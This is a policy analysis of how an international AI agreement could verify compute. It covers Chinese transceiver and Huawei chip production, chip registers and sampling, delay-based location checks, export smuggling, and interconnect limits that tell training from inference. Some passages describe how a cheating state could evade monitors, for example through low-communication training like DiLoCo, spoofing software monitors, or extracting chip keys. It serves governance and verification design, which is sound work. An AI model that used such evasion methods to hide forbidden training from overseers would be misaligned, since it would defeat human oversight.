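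But Innolight also depends on the United States. American cloud companies account for more than 60% of its business, and most high-end lasers come from outside China. Laser makers, in turn, depend on China. Quinn's *China, the FCC, and the Logic of Transceivers* shows this by tracing the modules back to their raw materials. The lasers use indium phosphide, and China could restrict the materials and small optical parts that laser makers need. Cignal AI compares the situation to mutually assured destruction. Chinese suppliers have also been building factories in Thailand and Indonesia, so a rule based on the country of manufacture would be fairly easy to avoid.

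The US government spent much of 2026 considering a ban on imports of new Chinese transceiver models, and on 4 August Reuters reported that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, was drafting one. Officials feared that Chinese suppliers could steal data, install malware or disrupt service, according to Business Standard's *US drafting ban on Chinese data centre networking devices, says report*. Hendel and Desrochers (2026), in *Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear*, heard about the same discussions from three industry officials. Shares in Lumentum, Coherent and Applied Optoelectronics rose sharply on the news. Nine days later, a trade association whose members include large cloud companies urged the FCC not to restrict transceivers.

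A related FCC rule did take effect on 13 October. It stops the agency from approving equipment that contains certain components, including transceivers, made by companies on its national security list. The largest Chinese transceiver makers weren't on that list, so the rule didn't apply to them.

By November the FCC was considering a much milder ban, which might apply only to modules running at 3.2 terabits a second and take full effect in 2029. Few buyers will be able to get those modules before 2028. Microsoft still urged the government to drop the idea, according to BolNews' *Microsoft Opposes US Ban on Chinese AI Data Center Parts*. In late November the FCC's additions to the list covered drones, routers, power inverters and advanced robots, according to Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026), but not transceivers. There was still no ban nearly four months after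 the first report.

Officials named three dangers, and Quinn finds only disruption plausible. Cloud companies encrypt their data before it reaches the transceiver, which cannot store the data or send it elsewhere. So although Chinese suppliers can withhold transceivers, Beijing cannot use the ones already in American data centres to see what the accelerators are doing.

### What China makes for itself

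Huawei is the leading Chinese accelerator company. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, compared with NVIDIA's 5.9 million. In rated processing power, that is 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for NVIDIA, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much. The figure rises to 6% if Huawei's output is at the high end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range and NVIDIA's is at the low end.

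SMIC, Huawei's main foundry, has no EUV machines because the Dutch government has blocked their sale to China since 2019. It instead uses immersion DUV machines and prints the most detailed layers of a chip two to four times, which produces finer lines than a single exposure could. This method, called multi-patterning, allowed SMIC to sell 7-nanometre chips in 2022.

The method is slow and wasteful. The American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent, with yields as low as 20%. An Ascend chip takes about eight months from wafer to finished product, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Chinese firms still depend on ASML for most of the machines, and accounted for 70% of its immersion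 sales in 2024. A Huawei-backed start-up has built an advanced DUV prototype, but analysts think it is years from matching ASML in volume production, according to the Taiwanese journalist 田, in *美禁令催出「中國版輝達」*.

Analysts disagree about what most limits Huawei's AI chip production. The American Enterprise Institute considers the processor dies the hardest part to replicate, while Epoch AI considers memory the main limit in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* fits better with Epoch AI's view. It estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, enough for tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if all of that capacity went to them.

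Epoch AI's breakdown of the 1.5 million accelerators shows how scarce fast memory is. Half of them, 750,000, probably use a slower kind that Chinese factories can make in quantity. Another 430,000 depend on foreign HBM, mostly from a stockpile that Chinese companies built up before American controls took effect in December 2024. Only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and the remaining 80,000 use smuggled memory. The stockpile should run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of NVIDIA's until 2028.

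Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts Chinese memory one generation behind the leaders, while Epoch AI puts it two behind. Epoch AI calculates that, even on very generous assumptions about new factories, Huawei would make only 12% to 18% as much in 2030 as NVIDIA is likely to make in 2028. Huawei raised the price of one Ascend model by 60%, citing tight supplies, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*.

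The production figures are less certain than they look, even for a year that is already over.

| Source of estimate | AI chips made in 2025 |
|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 (all of China) |
| SemiAnalysis | 200,000 to 300,000 |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000 to 400,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 |

The first three come from McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which tested 800,000 as a deliberately high assumption. Epoch AI later estimated the same number. The estimates differ partly because the older ones were forecasts. They also differ because TSMC had made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of American controls, and outsiders didn't know how many were left or how much memory Huawei had to go with them.

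Some of the confusion comes from mixing up dies and finished chips. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. The main Ascend models have two processor dies each, so the plan would supply only up to about 800,000 accelerators. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million accelerators would need about 3 million dies.

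Errors of this size would be serious for a treaty. The highest and lowest estimates for Huawei in 2025 differ by 600,000 chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found that Huawei's best chip that year performed about 60% as well as an H100. At that rate, the disputed chips would match about 360,000 H100s, enough for 11 simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^26 operations each. Analysts working from leaks, teardowns and supply models can show that Huawei is far behind NVIDIA, but they can't count its chips nearly well enough to enforce a threshold.

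### Is time running out?

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the period when hardware controls are practical is ending. Of the 20 proposed mechanisms Ansari reviewed, the ones a treaty would need most, such as meters inside the chip that count its operations, are also the least developed. Drawing on an earlier estimate, Ansari allows 18 months to four years for chip companies to develop them, then four more years before enough chips in use have them. If work began in April 2026, that point would come between late 2031 and the spring of 2034. Such features can be introduced through a few companies because chip manufacturing is concentrated, and Ansari expects that concentration to last about that long and perhaps no longer.

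Manufacturing will probably stay concentrated beyond 2030, measured by share of output. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines before then, and Huawei remains far behind even in Epoch's generous scenario. But Huawei's small share could still include enough chips for several large training runs. On paper, its 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 would be enough for 27 of the same 10^26 runs at once. The real number would be much lower, because half the chips have slow memory and Huawei's software is immature. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, then went back to NVIDIA. Even a fifth of the capacity on paper would be enough for five runs.

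A plan that depends on putting meters into Western chips and leaving China no alternative is already too late. A plan that both governments accept has more time. It depends on how many advanced chip factories inspectors have to visit. Chinese factories would add to that number, but not necessarily make it unmanageable. China would have to put the same features into its own chips, which is more a political problem than a manufacturing one.

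American policy may also be shortening the time available, since export controls encourage China to replace American technology. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that even conditions on permitted sales may have this effect. Beijing has reportedly approved some purchases of foreign chips only if the buyer also buys Chinese ones.

Ansari's timetable applies to features that chip companies have yet to build, and inspectors could count accelerators at the factory without them. Until they start, the stock of chips that nobody counted when they were made will keep growing. Faster production will reduce these chips' share of the total, since Epoch AI expects NVIDIA alone to make nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028. But NVIDIA's 2026 output would still be enough for about 700 of the 10^26 runs at once.

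### Where rivals could count together

Transceivers are useful only for denial. Telecoms and energy companies buy them too, and the number per accelerator depends on how an operator designs its network, so inspectors couldn't reliably estimate the number of chips by counting transceivers. Switches and network cards have the same problem, and they have so many suppliers that they offer little opportunity for denial. The United States already uses export controls for denial at the accelerator design stage. NVIDIA's and Huawei's order records could support a joint count, but only as declarations that inspectors would have to check against physical chips.

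Lithography machines are probably the best equipment to withhold, because ASML has no real competitor. A shared register of where the machines went could also help inspectors find an undeclared chip factory, since ASML shipped only 374 DUV machines in 2024, of which 129 were immersion models. The register wouldn't show how many accelerators the factory made. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that the 90 or so machines Chinese firms bought in 2024 could process several million 7-nanometre wafers a year, but SemiAnalysis's figure for SMIC's advanced capacity at the end of 2025 works out at about 540,000 wafers a year.

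Limiting chip production can conflict with monitoring it. Immersion lithography machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML staff often provide it inside Chinese factories. The American Enterprise Institute wants allied governments to end this servicing for machines that can make advanced chips. That would reduce Chinese production, but it would also remove outsiders who regularly see the machines.

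High-bandwidth memory (HBM) would make a good cross-check. It has few uses outside accelerators, and each accelerator model that uses it needs a known number of stacks, so the supply of stacks limits how many of those accelerators anyone can make. However, a count of HBM alone would have missed half of Huawei's estimated production this year, because those chips use other memory. Server assembly could provide a second check by showing which chips went into which machines, but too many companies assemble servers for this to be a reliable first count.

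The remaining places to count accelerators are the foundry and the packaging plant. At the foundry, inspectors would have to sort accelerator dies from phone chips and allow for yields, which companies treat as trade secrets. The packaging plant seems the better place to count, because the dies and memory are assembled there into a recognisable accelerator and final testing removes defective units. Even an accelerator without HBM has to pass through this stage if it has two processor dies to join.

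American rules already require some of the information needed to verify limits. Foundries and packaging firms must treat advanced processor chips as controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise, and a rule of 19 November 2026 made that harder to show, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). In January 2026 the United States began requiring NVIDIA's H200 chips to pass through an American testing laboratory on their way to China, to collect a 25% tariff. A government can evidently route a whole class of chips through one checkpoint, though only American officials control this one.

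A joint count would have to cover both TSMC's packaging lines and the Chinese plants that package Ascend chips. Even then, it would not include the millions of accelerators made before the inspectors arrived, which they would have to find by other means.

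## Counting chips and keeping track of where they are

Inspectors can match an accelerator in a data centre to a factory count only if someone has tracked it since it left the factory. Most proposals would use a register that lists every accelerator with its owner and location.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes an early and detailed version of a chip register. It begins with cameras on the key machines in chip factories. If silicon goes missing while it is being cut, packaged or shipped, the last company to hold it is responsible. Each finished chip has a unique serial number that people can read on the chip and software can also read. When the chip reaches its buyer, the register links that number to the buyer.

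After that, the record has to be updated whenever a chip moves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require governments to give a monitoring body 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within one country. For a move between countries, both governments and the monitoring body would agree on the route and on who holds the chips along the way. Once an operator had installed the chips, the register would list their location, type, quantity and serial numbers, as well as the network equipment that goes with them.

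Inspectors then test the register by asking to see particular chips. A matching serial number shows that the operator still has the chip and has not resold it. An operator that does not want foreigners in its building could remove the storage drives from the server containing the chip and send the server to a neutral site for inspection. Scher and Thiergart suggest that security cameras could help confirm that declared chips stay where they are between visits.

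A resale goes through the same steps as the first sale. Someone must witness a chip's destruction, because otherwise an operator could explain any missing chip by claiming that it had failed and been scrapped. The draft treaty would ban destroying AI chips without oversight.

Little of this is technically difficult. Data-centre operators buy most accelerators, and Shavit thinks they are well able to report transfers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says much the same of chip makers and resellers, and proposes starting with a registry of transfers and adding random audits later. Agreeing on who keeps the registry is harder. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a central, tamper-resistant database, perhaps run by a new international body modelled on the IAEA. It warns that without regular checks the system could become symbolic.

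### Chips already sold

A register started today would begin with about 20 million accelerators already in use, in storage or lost. The draft treaty would give governments 120 days to find their larger clusters, list the chips and move them to monitored sites. It cites the 1991 START I treaty as a precedent, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their declared strategic arms. But listing 20 million chips in 120 days would mean recording nearly 170,000 a day, even without moving any of them.

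Serial numbers make it easier to account for chips that have already been made. If NVIDIA gave inspectors the serial number of every accelerator it had ever made, they could cross off each one found in an inventory and list the rest as missing. Some of the missing chips would have failed and been scrapped without any record, and nobody could now prove which. Still, the list would put an upper limit on the number of uncounted NVIDIA chips. Inspectors would need equally good records from Huawei, since outside estimates of its production differ widely.

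### Counting racks instead of chips

Newer systems give inspectors fewer objects to find. The world's 20 million accelerators would fill about 280,000 racks of 72 chips, or 2.5 million eight-chip servers. A full rack is also hard to move unnoticed because it is heavy and needs liquid cooling. Single cards and eight-chip servers are much easier to resell in small lots.

However, inspectors can't determine the number of chips just by counting racks, because technicians replace faulty parts, spares sit in storage, and a rack with some chips missing can look complete from the outside. The register should link every chip to its rack, and inspectors should read the serial numbers electronically as well as walk the aisles. A missing rack also matters more than a missing server did, since its 72 Rubin chips can do roughly the work of 288 H100s.

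### How many chips to check

Inspectors do not need to examine every chip. Suppose a fraction f of the chips on the register is missing and inspectors pick chips at random. Each pick has a probability of 1 − f of landing on a chip that is really there, so the probability that n picks all miss the gap is about

(1 − f)^n.

If 1% of the chips are missing, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, because the probability that all 300 miss is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The size of the stock hardly affects this result, but it does affect how many chips make up 1%. In a worldwide register of 20.2 million chips, 1% is 202,000 chips.

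| Chips missing | Share of the register | Random checks for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 202,000 | 1% | 300 |
| 32,000 (a 90-day run of 10^26 operations on H100s) | 0.16% | 1,900 |
| 8,000 (the same run on Rubin chips) | 0.04% | 7,600 |

These are small numbers for a worldwide inspectorate, but they assume that the checks are independent. Suppose an operator has removed whole racks, and inspectors check 300 chips by reading every serial number in five racks. This amounts to only five independent checks, so their chance of detecting a 1% shortfall falls from 95% to about 5%. The numbers also assume that the operator doesn't have time to move chips to the chosen site after learning which ones the inspectors want to see.

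Honest operators will have gaps in their records too. If 1% of chips were away for repair without a record, 300 checks would find about three missing. Inspectors would have to investigate each one, but a missing chip would not by itself prove a violation.

Shavit's own plan needs more checks because inspectors would also look for traces of a forbidden training run, which only some chips would hold. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 operations among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people, compared with the IAEA's 280 active inspectors in 2021. Larger runs take fewer checks, with about 6,000 a year needed for a run of 1.3 × 10^26 operations among 10 million H100s. The world now has about twice as many accelerators as Shavit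 assumed, which would roughly double these figures.

Inspectors draw all of these samples from the register, so they can find out that a declared chip is missing but not that an undeclared one exists. To detect undeclared chips, they need the factory count and a way to find hidden data centres.

### Measuring distance by delay

Between visits, a verifier could check remotely where chips are. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond. If the reply takes one millisecond, the signal has covered at most 200 km there and back, so the chip is within 100 km of the server.

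The result is a maximum distance because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. A slow reply is therefore weak evidence of where a chip is, but a fast one is possible only if the chip is nearby. A ten-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore would show that the chip is within 1,000 km, and Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km away. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from a Washington think tank, recommends the method for confirming that a chip is not in China. The method need not reveal the chip's exact position or what it is computing. Researchers have already demonstrated it on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

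The timing shows only where the secret key is. Scher and Thiergart call protecting the key the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. CNAS points out that designers of commercial security features do not usually plan for a well-funded attacker who has the hardware in hand, and a government cheating on a treaty would be such an attacker. Tamper-resistant chips would help, and so would inspections, since Shavit expects most physical attacks to leave damage that an inspector could find.

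Verifying a treaty is harder than checking one's own products. The manufacturer installs the key, so the other side would want proof that the manufacturer had not kept a copy. Both sides would also have to trust the servers that do the timing.

The method does not work on chips that are switched off. Avellar and Grunewald note that it gives little information during shipping and storage. They suggest using it as a first check, followed by video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. Video costs less than a visit but is easier to stage, and AI can now generate convincing footage.

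### NVIDIA's software

NVIDIA already sells a remote checking tool, Fleet Intelligence. It announced the tool in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips, and confirmed to Reuters that it could show which country the chips were in, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026) explains that every NVIDIA data-centre GPU leaves the factory with a digital certificate, which software uses to sign readings such as power use, temperature and network delay before sending them to NVIDIA. The company and American officials can then check whether the chips are still at the site named on the export licence.

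On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI to use the software, and that it would check customers' sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about 0.5% of the world's accelerators, but enough to show that the method works outside a laboratory.

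In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, later recalled that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

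### The Chip Security Act

The association was objecting to the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025. By November 2026 the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to keep it in the final version, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

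Eastland's sources expected few changes to the Act, so its likely terms are those in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version from June. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a reliable way of checking that advanced AI chips sent abroad had not gone to an embargoed country. Companies might satisfy this with on-site audits, regular statements from a trusted company that controls the chips, or delay checks. CSET concluded in September that delay checks were the cheapest of the three, according to Infobae.

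The department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply this information. But the Act would not direct the department to require a kill switch, or any location feature that needs physical changes to the hardware. It excludes the chips inside network switches, and lets the department waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness.

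The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would need ten extra staff and $12 million through 2031. Record-keeping seems cheap, at least when exporters do most of the work. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that location features could make the chips less secure. The bill's June text rules out directing the department to require anything that would meaningfully weaken a chip's security, but this does not guarantee that the features will be well engineered.

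The United States would then have something close to a national register of its exported chips. The Act's main gap for arms control is that it does not cover chips inside the United States, the ones a rival would most want to count.

### Four years of tracking exports

The United States has restricted sales of advanced accelerators to China since October 2022. Its experience is a good test of how well a government can track chips without help from the country they end up in.

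Tracking of exported chips has been poor. CNAS found in 2024 that neither exporters nor Commerce officials had a reliable way to know who held a chip after export. It cites 2,400 chips that were in an approved country for an inspection and went to China afterwards, which shows that a single visit is not enough. Transformer describes a Financial Times investigation that traced $1 billion worth of NVIDIA chips to China in three months. At an assumed $40,000 each, that would be 25,000 chips, most of the number needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 operations.

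In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Four months earlier it had indicted three Chinese nationals over shipments through other countries. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* quotes a senator's office on reports of at least eight smuggling networks, each with deals worth more than $100 million. These figures can't be reliably added together because they may overlap and several are still allegations.

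NVIDIA's account has changed. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. In October 2026 the company called the known cases "insignificant" compared with the computing power China already had. CafeF reported in headlines in early December that Huang had acknowledged some diversion.

Some chips may have reached Chinese companies without being smuggled. When the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it did not make clear whether American firms still needed a licence to sell to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. On 31 May 2026 it issued guidance confirming that they did, but it let companies keep using chips they had already bought without a licence. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from a research institute that wants stronger controls,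 interprets this as an admission of a year without enforcement. The department did not describe it that way, but FDD is right that nobody knows how many chips were involved. A register would have recorded those sales whether or not they needed a licence.

A chip found in China may have been sold there legally rather than smuggled. Since January 2026, under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), American officials have considered some sales to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. To tell a legal chip from a diverted one of the same model, an inspector would need the chip's serial number and sales record.

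### When the user is somewhere else

Even a perfect record of locations would not show who was using the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* describes Chinese companies using American accelerators installed in nearby countries. The companies use the chips over the internet, so the chips stay at their registered locations. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had long advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

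That changed on 19 November 2026, when a new rule took effect. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that gives companies from China or other embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power. According to BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

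The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, and the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a figure of about 750. At 40% utilisation, that many H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule applies to customers far too small to train a frontier model by themselves.

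The rule counts linked data centres together, so operators cannot stay under the limit by dividing a customer's work between them. Operators already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can cover chips installed abroad years ago if their owner starts renting them to a restricted customer. BIS expects exporters to keep records of how data centres check who owns their customers, and to treat missing information as a warning sign.

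Enforcement therefore depends heavily on ownership paperwork, which has not worked well for the chips themselves. Other governments may help. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

The customer's nationality might matter less under an arms-control agreement. If the agreement banned training runs above a certain size, such a run would be a violation no matter who rented the chips. But the parties would still have to decide whether to hold the customer's government or the data centre's host government responsible. Inspectors might have no right to enter a data centre in a country outside the agreement.

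### What cooperation would fix

Most of the diversion since 2022 results from the policy of denying chips to China. Chinese buyers will pay well for restricted chips, and the Chinese government has no duty to report their arrival. If an agreement limited how countries used chips but allowed their sale, a Chinese owner could declare an accelerator and keep it. Inspectors would record that it was in China and would not need to trace how it got there.

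Owners of smuggled chips would declare them only if they trusted that they could keep them and would not be prosecuted. The United States might find such an amnesty hard to accept. If it kept its export controls, buyers would still have a reason to hide new chips, which would make the register less complete.

Other failures would occur even if governments acted in good faith. Companies would make mistakes in their records, go bankrupt, or scrap old servers without telling anyone. Chips in storage would not respond to a delay check, and some chips that predate the register would never be found. Regular audits and a margin for unexplained losses could keep these problems manageable, provided the margin was much smaller than the number of chips needed for a forbidden run.

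The smuggling cases are a weaker guide to how well a register would work against a government that signed an agreement and meant to cheat. Most of the suspects were private traders and companies, and the authorities in the United States and Singapore could charge them. A government hiding its own chips could order its companies and customs officers to help, and its police would not look for the chips.

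## Limiting and monitoring the network between chips

A register can record which rack an accelerator is in, but not whether the chip is training a new model or answering users' questions. Traffic on the cables leaving the rack is a better indication, because training sends far more data along them than inference does. An agreement could set an interconnect limit, which caps the flow of data between pods and makes a large training run impractically slow. It could also require a network tap, which copies the traffic so that a verifier can check it against the operator's declaration.

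### Why training fills the network

In a large training run, each pod typically trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the text. The pods therefore calculate different corrections to the model's weights, called gradients, and must average them at every step to keep the copies from drifting apart. There is one gradient for every weight, so a full set takes up about as much space as the model itself. Each pod sends one full set and receives another at every step.

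Copies of a model that serve users have nothing to average. One pod receives a question, works out the answer and sends it back without involving the other pods. The text travels as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and about two bytes are enough to identify each one. Chips inside a pod exchange a great deal of data both in training and in serving users, so the difference in traffic appears only at the pod's boundary.

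In 2024, Kulp and colleagues proposed using this difference in what they called a "fixed set". Manufacturers would join a small group of chips tightly together and make the group hard to connect to other chips. Later that year, Scher and Thiergart proposed putting the restriction in the network equipment instead of the chips. Links inside each pod would stay fast, while a device at the pod's edge would slow traffic in and out. Operators could add these devices to chips they already own, but inspectors would need access to the building to confirm that the devices were in place.

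### A limit for one large model

Scher and Thiergart calculated an example limit from Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights. Meta trained it mostly with 128 H100s to each copy, so they took 128 chips as the size of a pod. At two bytes per gradient, a full set comes to 810 gigabytes. A training step took about 6.2 seconds, so each pod needs

810 GB ÷ 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB/s in each direction.

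For inference, they used Meta's finding that 16 chips could read about 5,000 tokens of users' text a second, which scales up to 40,000 for a pod of 128. The model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify one. There are eight bits in a byte, which gives

40,000 × 17 ÷ 8 ≈ 85 KB/s.

Writing the answers is slower work and needs only about 17 KB/s. Training therefore needs roughly 1.5 million times as much capacity as inference.

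A state that meant to cheat, however, would use low-communication training methods, in which pods exchange data less often and compress what they send. Scher and Thiergart allowed for a hundredfold reduction from each, or 10,000-fold together. The pod would then exchange about 8.1 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s.

A useful limit has to lie between the 85 KB/s that inference needs and the 13.1 MB/s that the low-communication training run needs. The suggested limit of 1 megabit a second in each direction, or 125 KB/s, would give inference about 50% more bandwidth than it needs, but the training run would need 105 times as much as the limit allows. Each exchange would take 18 hours instead of about ten minutes, and a 90-day training run would take about 25 years.

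The same limit would make legitimate work impractical unless it had exceptions. A model's weights take up as much space as a set of gradients, so a pod would need 75 days to load a model before running it. Scher and Thiergart propose a physical switch that opens a fast connection for short periods, perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 gigabits a second, a common speed inside data centres, loading would take about 16 seconds.

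An opening large enough to load a model's weights is also large enough to pass a set of gradients for training. But with one exchange every 48 hours, the copies would have to train separately for nearly 28,000 steps between exchanges, and the low-communication experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite went no higher than 500 steps. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, suggest a stricter procedure, in which the weights first go to a server the verifier trusts, which confirms that they are allowed in. They also point out that loading sends data in only one direction, whereas training needs both.

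Engineers can also divide a model by its layers, giving each pod a few of them. The pods then pass each other intermediate results for each token instead of gradients for each weight. This narrows the gap between training and inference to perhaps a thousandfold, which makes this kind of training harder to prevent with a limit. Even so, Scher and Thiergart calculated that a model designed for the purpose would train at only 12.5 tokens a second under their limit. A further hundredfold saving would raise that to 1,250, still about 2,000 times slower than Meta's run.

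### How much room newer chips leave

Scher and Thiergart meant their numbers only as an illustration, and newer equipment has already changed them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin made a similar estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, on a pod of 72 chips. If a training step took 10 seconds, each pod would need about 134 GB/s in each direction, close to the earlier estimate. But inference could need up to 1.4 MB/s, 11 times the proposed limit, because each chip now handles about 30 times as many tokens as in Meta's test.

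On these figures, training needs only about 100,000 times as much capacity as inference. If we again assume that low-communication methods cut training's needs 10,000-fold, a limit just high enough for inference would slow a forbidden run about tenfold. A 90-day run would then take two and a half years, which is probably enough to deter most cheating, but the safety margin is much smaller than the ratio of 1.5 million suggests. Compressing the text would recover some of that margin, since Scher and Thiergart think a token could take up less than one bit.

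The parties would therefore have to recalculate the limit for each generation of chips, and probably for each kind of service.

### A test on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tested the idea on real hardware. They used two Microsoft Azure cloud servers joined by a single Ethernet link. Each server had two A100s, the NVIDIA model before the H100. Software on each server measured the data crossing the link and raised an alarm if the flow exceeded 1 MB/s or if more than 2 GB crossed within an hour.

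As examples of forbidden work, they further trained two small language models on web text. One has 8 billion weights, and the other uses only some of its weights for each token. As examples of permitted work, they ran existing models that generate text, images and five-second videos. They then trained the 8-billion-weight model again using DiLoCo, the best-known low-communication training method.

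| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| DiLoCo training, with an exchange every 500 steps | Almost none, then bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s |
| Generating text | About 10 KB/s |
| Generating images | Up to about 700 KB/s |
| Generating videos | Below 1 MB/s, with longer gaps between bursts |

Ordinary training produced at least 200,000 times as much traffic as text generation, so it was easy to tell from inference. Image generation came closest to causing a false alarm. The servers produced only one image every two seconds, so a busier service would probably exceed 1 MB/s. Scher and Thiergart had foreseen this problem and suggested that some pods might have to handle only text, with extra supervision for the rest. Video was less of a problem because each clip takes so much computing that the servers send one only occasionally.

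DiLoCo cut the total traffic about a hundredfold, from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The software still detected it because each burst was at least 150 times the alarm level. The bursts could be that large only because nothing was slowing the link. The run therefore shows that a monitor can recognise basic DiLoCo, but it is weaker evidence of how much a hard cap would slow the training. Simple arithmetic suggests that under a 1 MB/s cap, each exchange for this model would take more than four hours. The same cap would slow Scher and Thiergart's low-communication run of the 405-billion-weight model by a factor of only 13.

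The prototype could not be used to check a hostile state. Its software ran on the operator's own servers, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". It took a reading only every 15 seconds, although exchanges between servers can finish in milliseconds, and it did not cover every network connection. The models tested were small enough to fit on one or two chips, and the test left out the experiments that take up much of an AI company's computing, as well as other uses of accelerators such as weather simulation.

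A treaty would need a separate device that the operator could not secretly reprogram. A 2026 prototype from Amodo, an engineering firm, comes closer to this. It uses a data processing unit, a network card with its own processor, to limit the traffic of a single tray of chips. Some companies already restrict outgoing traffic, though their aim is to stop thieves from copying a model's weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin give Anthropic as an example.

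### Training with fewer exchanges

Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", in 2023. Each pod starts with the same copy of the model and trains it alone for many steps. The pods then average the changes in their weights since the last exchange, use that average to update the shared model, and continue training from there. With 500 steps between exchanges, they communicate 500 times less often than if they did so after every step. However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them can lose some of what each has learned.

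The early results that Scher and Thiergart collected were good for small models and less clear for larger ones. On a model with 150 million weights, DiLoCo did about as well as ordinary training, even with 500 steps between exchanges. In 2024, Jaghouar and colleagues tried it on a model with 1.1 billion weights. It did slightly worse than ordinary training that used the same amount of computing when there were 125 steps between exchanges, and fell further behind with 500. Another group used a similar method on a model with 7 billion weights, but did not compare it with ordinary training on equal terms.

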